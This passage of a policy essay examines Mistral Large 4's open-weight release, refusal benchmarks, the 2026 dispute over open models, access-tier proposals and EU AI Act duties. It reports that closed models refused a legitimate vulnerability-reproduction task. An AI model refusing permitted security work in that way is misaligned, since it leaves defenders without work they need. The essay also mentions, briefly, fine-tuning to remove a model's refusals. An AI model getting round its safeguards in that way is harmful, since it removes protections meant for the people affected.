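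Mistral's second reason was that closed models refuse legitimate security work. On one test, a model has to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral reported that the preview of Large 4 scored 82%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task.

Those near-zero scores measure the models' willingness to comply rather than their skill. They are good evidence that closed providers block work that defenders need, since defenders often start fixing a flaw by proving that it is real. But attackers also need to reproduce vulnerabilities, so the scores cannot show that the refusals were a mistake.

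The safeguard Mistral describes for the published model is the model's own training. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests from three public benchmarks, up from 95% for the preview. On the same requests, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. Mistral also says Large 4 does defensive work without unnecessary refusals.

This result is good for careless deployers, who get the refusals without doing anything. The result may overstate how well the model separates attackers from defenders, because benchmark requests tend to be openly malicious, while real requests are often ambiguous.

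The figure also applies only to the model as Mistral released it. For an open model, it is at least as important to know what it can do once someone has removed its refusals. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available.

Mistral could do more for careless deployers at little cost by offering Large 4 in a ready-made package, with Shieldstral switched on and a standard set of questions. Shieldstral needs one 16 GB card, a small addition to the hardware for Large 4. Companies that host the model could do the same for their customers. None of this would affect hostile deployers, so the important decision in their case is whether Mistral publishes the weights at all.

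dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, offers a better rule than the founders' fourth premise. It assigns responsibility to whoever controlled the relevant decision. Model developers answer for training, testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Under this rule, a company that connects Large 4 to its customer database without any checks is responsible for the resulting leak. Mistral remains responsible for the decision to publish, because no deployer made it and none can reverse it.

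The fifth premise is therefore incomplete. Good tools may be all that a provider owes a careful deployer, but careless deployers also need safe defaults. The tools do not help people harmed by hostile deployers. The provider can protect those people only by assessing the model before release and withholding it if it is too dangerous. In 2024, Mensch did not expect that Mistral would ever need to withhold a model's weights.

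### The 2026 dispute over open-weight releases

By the summer of 2026, the US government was considering restrictions on open weights. The Chinese startup Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

On 24 July, more than 20 technology companies published the letter against broad restrictions on open models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). According to 杨's Chinese news report, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, the signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they too can be hacked or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. They argued that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models would make those risks worse, and they wanted targeted rules against improper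 distillation instead of general limits on open models.

OpenAI joined after the first signatories, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The list grew to more than 230 companies and organisations. Some of them sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how many businesses depend on open weights than of how safe open weights are.

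Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said bans would not address his main worry, that authoritarian governments might build the most powerful AI. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he also wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all models, open or closed, and warned that open models are hard to monitor.

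Amodei's position depends on what counts as a dangerous capability. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) calls his statement ambiguous, since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If strong hacking skills count, his position could eventually rule out many of the most useful open models. Large 4 would be an early test, because Mistral advertises its ability to find and reproduce vulnerabilities.

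A Centre for Future Generations proposal by Özcan and colleagues takes a middle course. Independent institutes would set risk thresholds, and developers would decide how openly to release a model based on how safe they can show it to be. Most models would stay freely available. Verified researchers could download the weights of models above a threshold, or work with those models in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

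The proposal would have changed the second step of the Large 4 release. Mistral already had a group of vetted partners, but before releasing the model more widely, it would have had to show that the model was below the threshold. Otherwise, it would have had to restrict the weights to verified users. Even then, a thief or a dishonest employee could leak a verified user's copy.

Supporters of open weights reply that a provider should be faulted only for the danger a release adds beyond what is already available. The Drupal founder would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that line, though he expected one eventually would.

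By this standard, Mistral had a good case for publishing Large 4, since an attacker who could not get it could use a stronger model. Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index gives Large 4 51%, behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. These scores do not support Stock's claim to Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

The weakness of this test is its moving baseline, an objection Petropoulos and colleagues make to OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss. If each new model is allowed to make an attack 10% easier than the last, no single release looks serious, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as easy. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide where to set it and how to deal with models from countries that ignored it.

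Another reply is that open models help defenders. Some customers already use Large 4 to look for weaknesses in their own applications, according to Stanciuc, and Hugging Face relied on an open model after its break-in. Established organisations can often get vetted access to a hosted model instead, so open models are most valuable to defenders who are too small or too far from the provider's home market to be vetted.

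The third reply concerns power. In *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026), Mensch says open source is essential to keep the best AI from ending up with "a few actors". The Drupal founder warns that expensive rules could protect the largest laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. Access tiers would worsen this problem if the laboratories ran them, because the laboratories would choose who gets the strongest models. A public body could run the tiers instead, and limiting the strictest tests to the most capable models would spare smaller developers most of the cost.

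Open weights do less for public oversight than Mistral suggested in 2023, when it expected outsiders to audit its models for flaws. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded that the open weights revealed little about the model's strengths and weaknesses. LeMagIT learned more from Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, which do not require public weights.

Astral Codex Ten is neutral on open weights and recommends waiting. It expects governments to act after the first serious attack, and puts closed models about six months ahead of open ones, a lead that gives society some time to prepare. The essay acknowledges that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Another problem with waiting is that a ban after the first attack would stop later releases, but the attackers and everyone else would still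 have the model they had already downloaded.

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when comparable open models already exist, as they did for Large 4. It is much weaker for a model clearly ahead of every other open one, where tiers are the better rule.

### What EU law asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than the AI industry usually does, as a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Under the Act, a company that builds a chatbot on Large 4 and sells it under its own name is the provider of an AI system, while Mistral is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model.

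| Role under the AI Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Mistral, for Large 4 | Document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy |
| Provider of an AI system | A company that sells a chatbot built on Large 4 | Tell people they are talking to an AI, with many more duties if the system is high-risk |
| Deployer | A clinic that buys the chatbot and uses it | Follow the instructions and oversee the system if it is high-risk |

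A bank that builds its own customer-service chatbot can be both the provider and the deployer of that system. Neither providers nor deployers have a general duty to run a guard model. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, do have to manage risks, and a guard model could help them do that.

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, the licence must allow free use, modification and distribution, and the weights and basic information about the model must be public. Providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Shieldstral probably falls outside these rules altogether, because a model that only answers yes-or-no questions is hardly general-purpose.

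The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. According to Dotson, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a plausible rate for these chips, they would pass the threshold in about 30 days, so Large 4 very probably counts as a model with systemic risk.

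For its largest models, Mistral thus has legal duties that it cannot pass on to deployers. Özcan and colleagues cite a report that Mistral also committed to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code puts more weight on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on them. In 2025 the same researchers criticised Mistral for publishing only a framework for moderating inputs, without further testing of its models' capabilities.

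Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so whoever does it will usually not take on Mistral's duties under the Act, though they may still break other laws.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment that added the ban also postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

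The ban gives companies whose products create or edit pictures of people a practical reason to check images. It matters much less for a chatbot built on Large 4 alone, which reads images but produces only text and code. A photo-editing service could use Shieldstral to check both the user's request and the finished picture. The request is often more informative, because an instruction to undress the person in a photograph is a clear violation, whereas a nude picture alone does not show whether the person is real or consented.

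One guard model would not be enough for such a service. Shieldstral makes mistakes on standard image benchmarks, and deployers cannot lawfully collect child abuse images to measure how often it misses them. They would need specialist detection tools for that material and a way for people to report pictures of themselves. An operator whose business is selling fake nudes will not run any of these checks, so the authorities will have to act against it directly.
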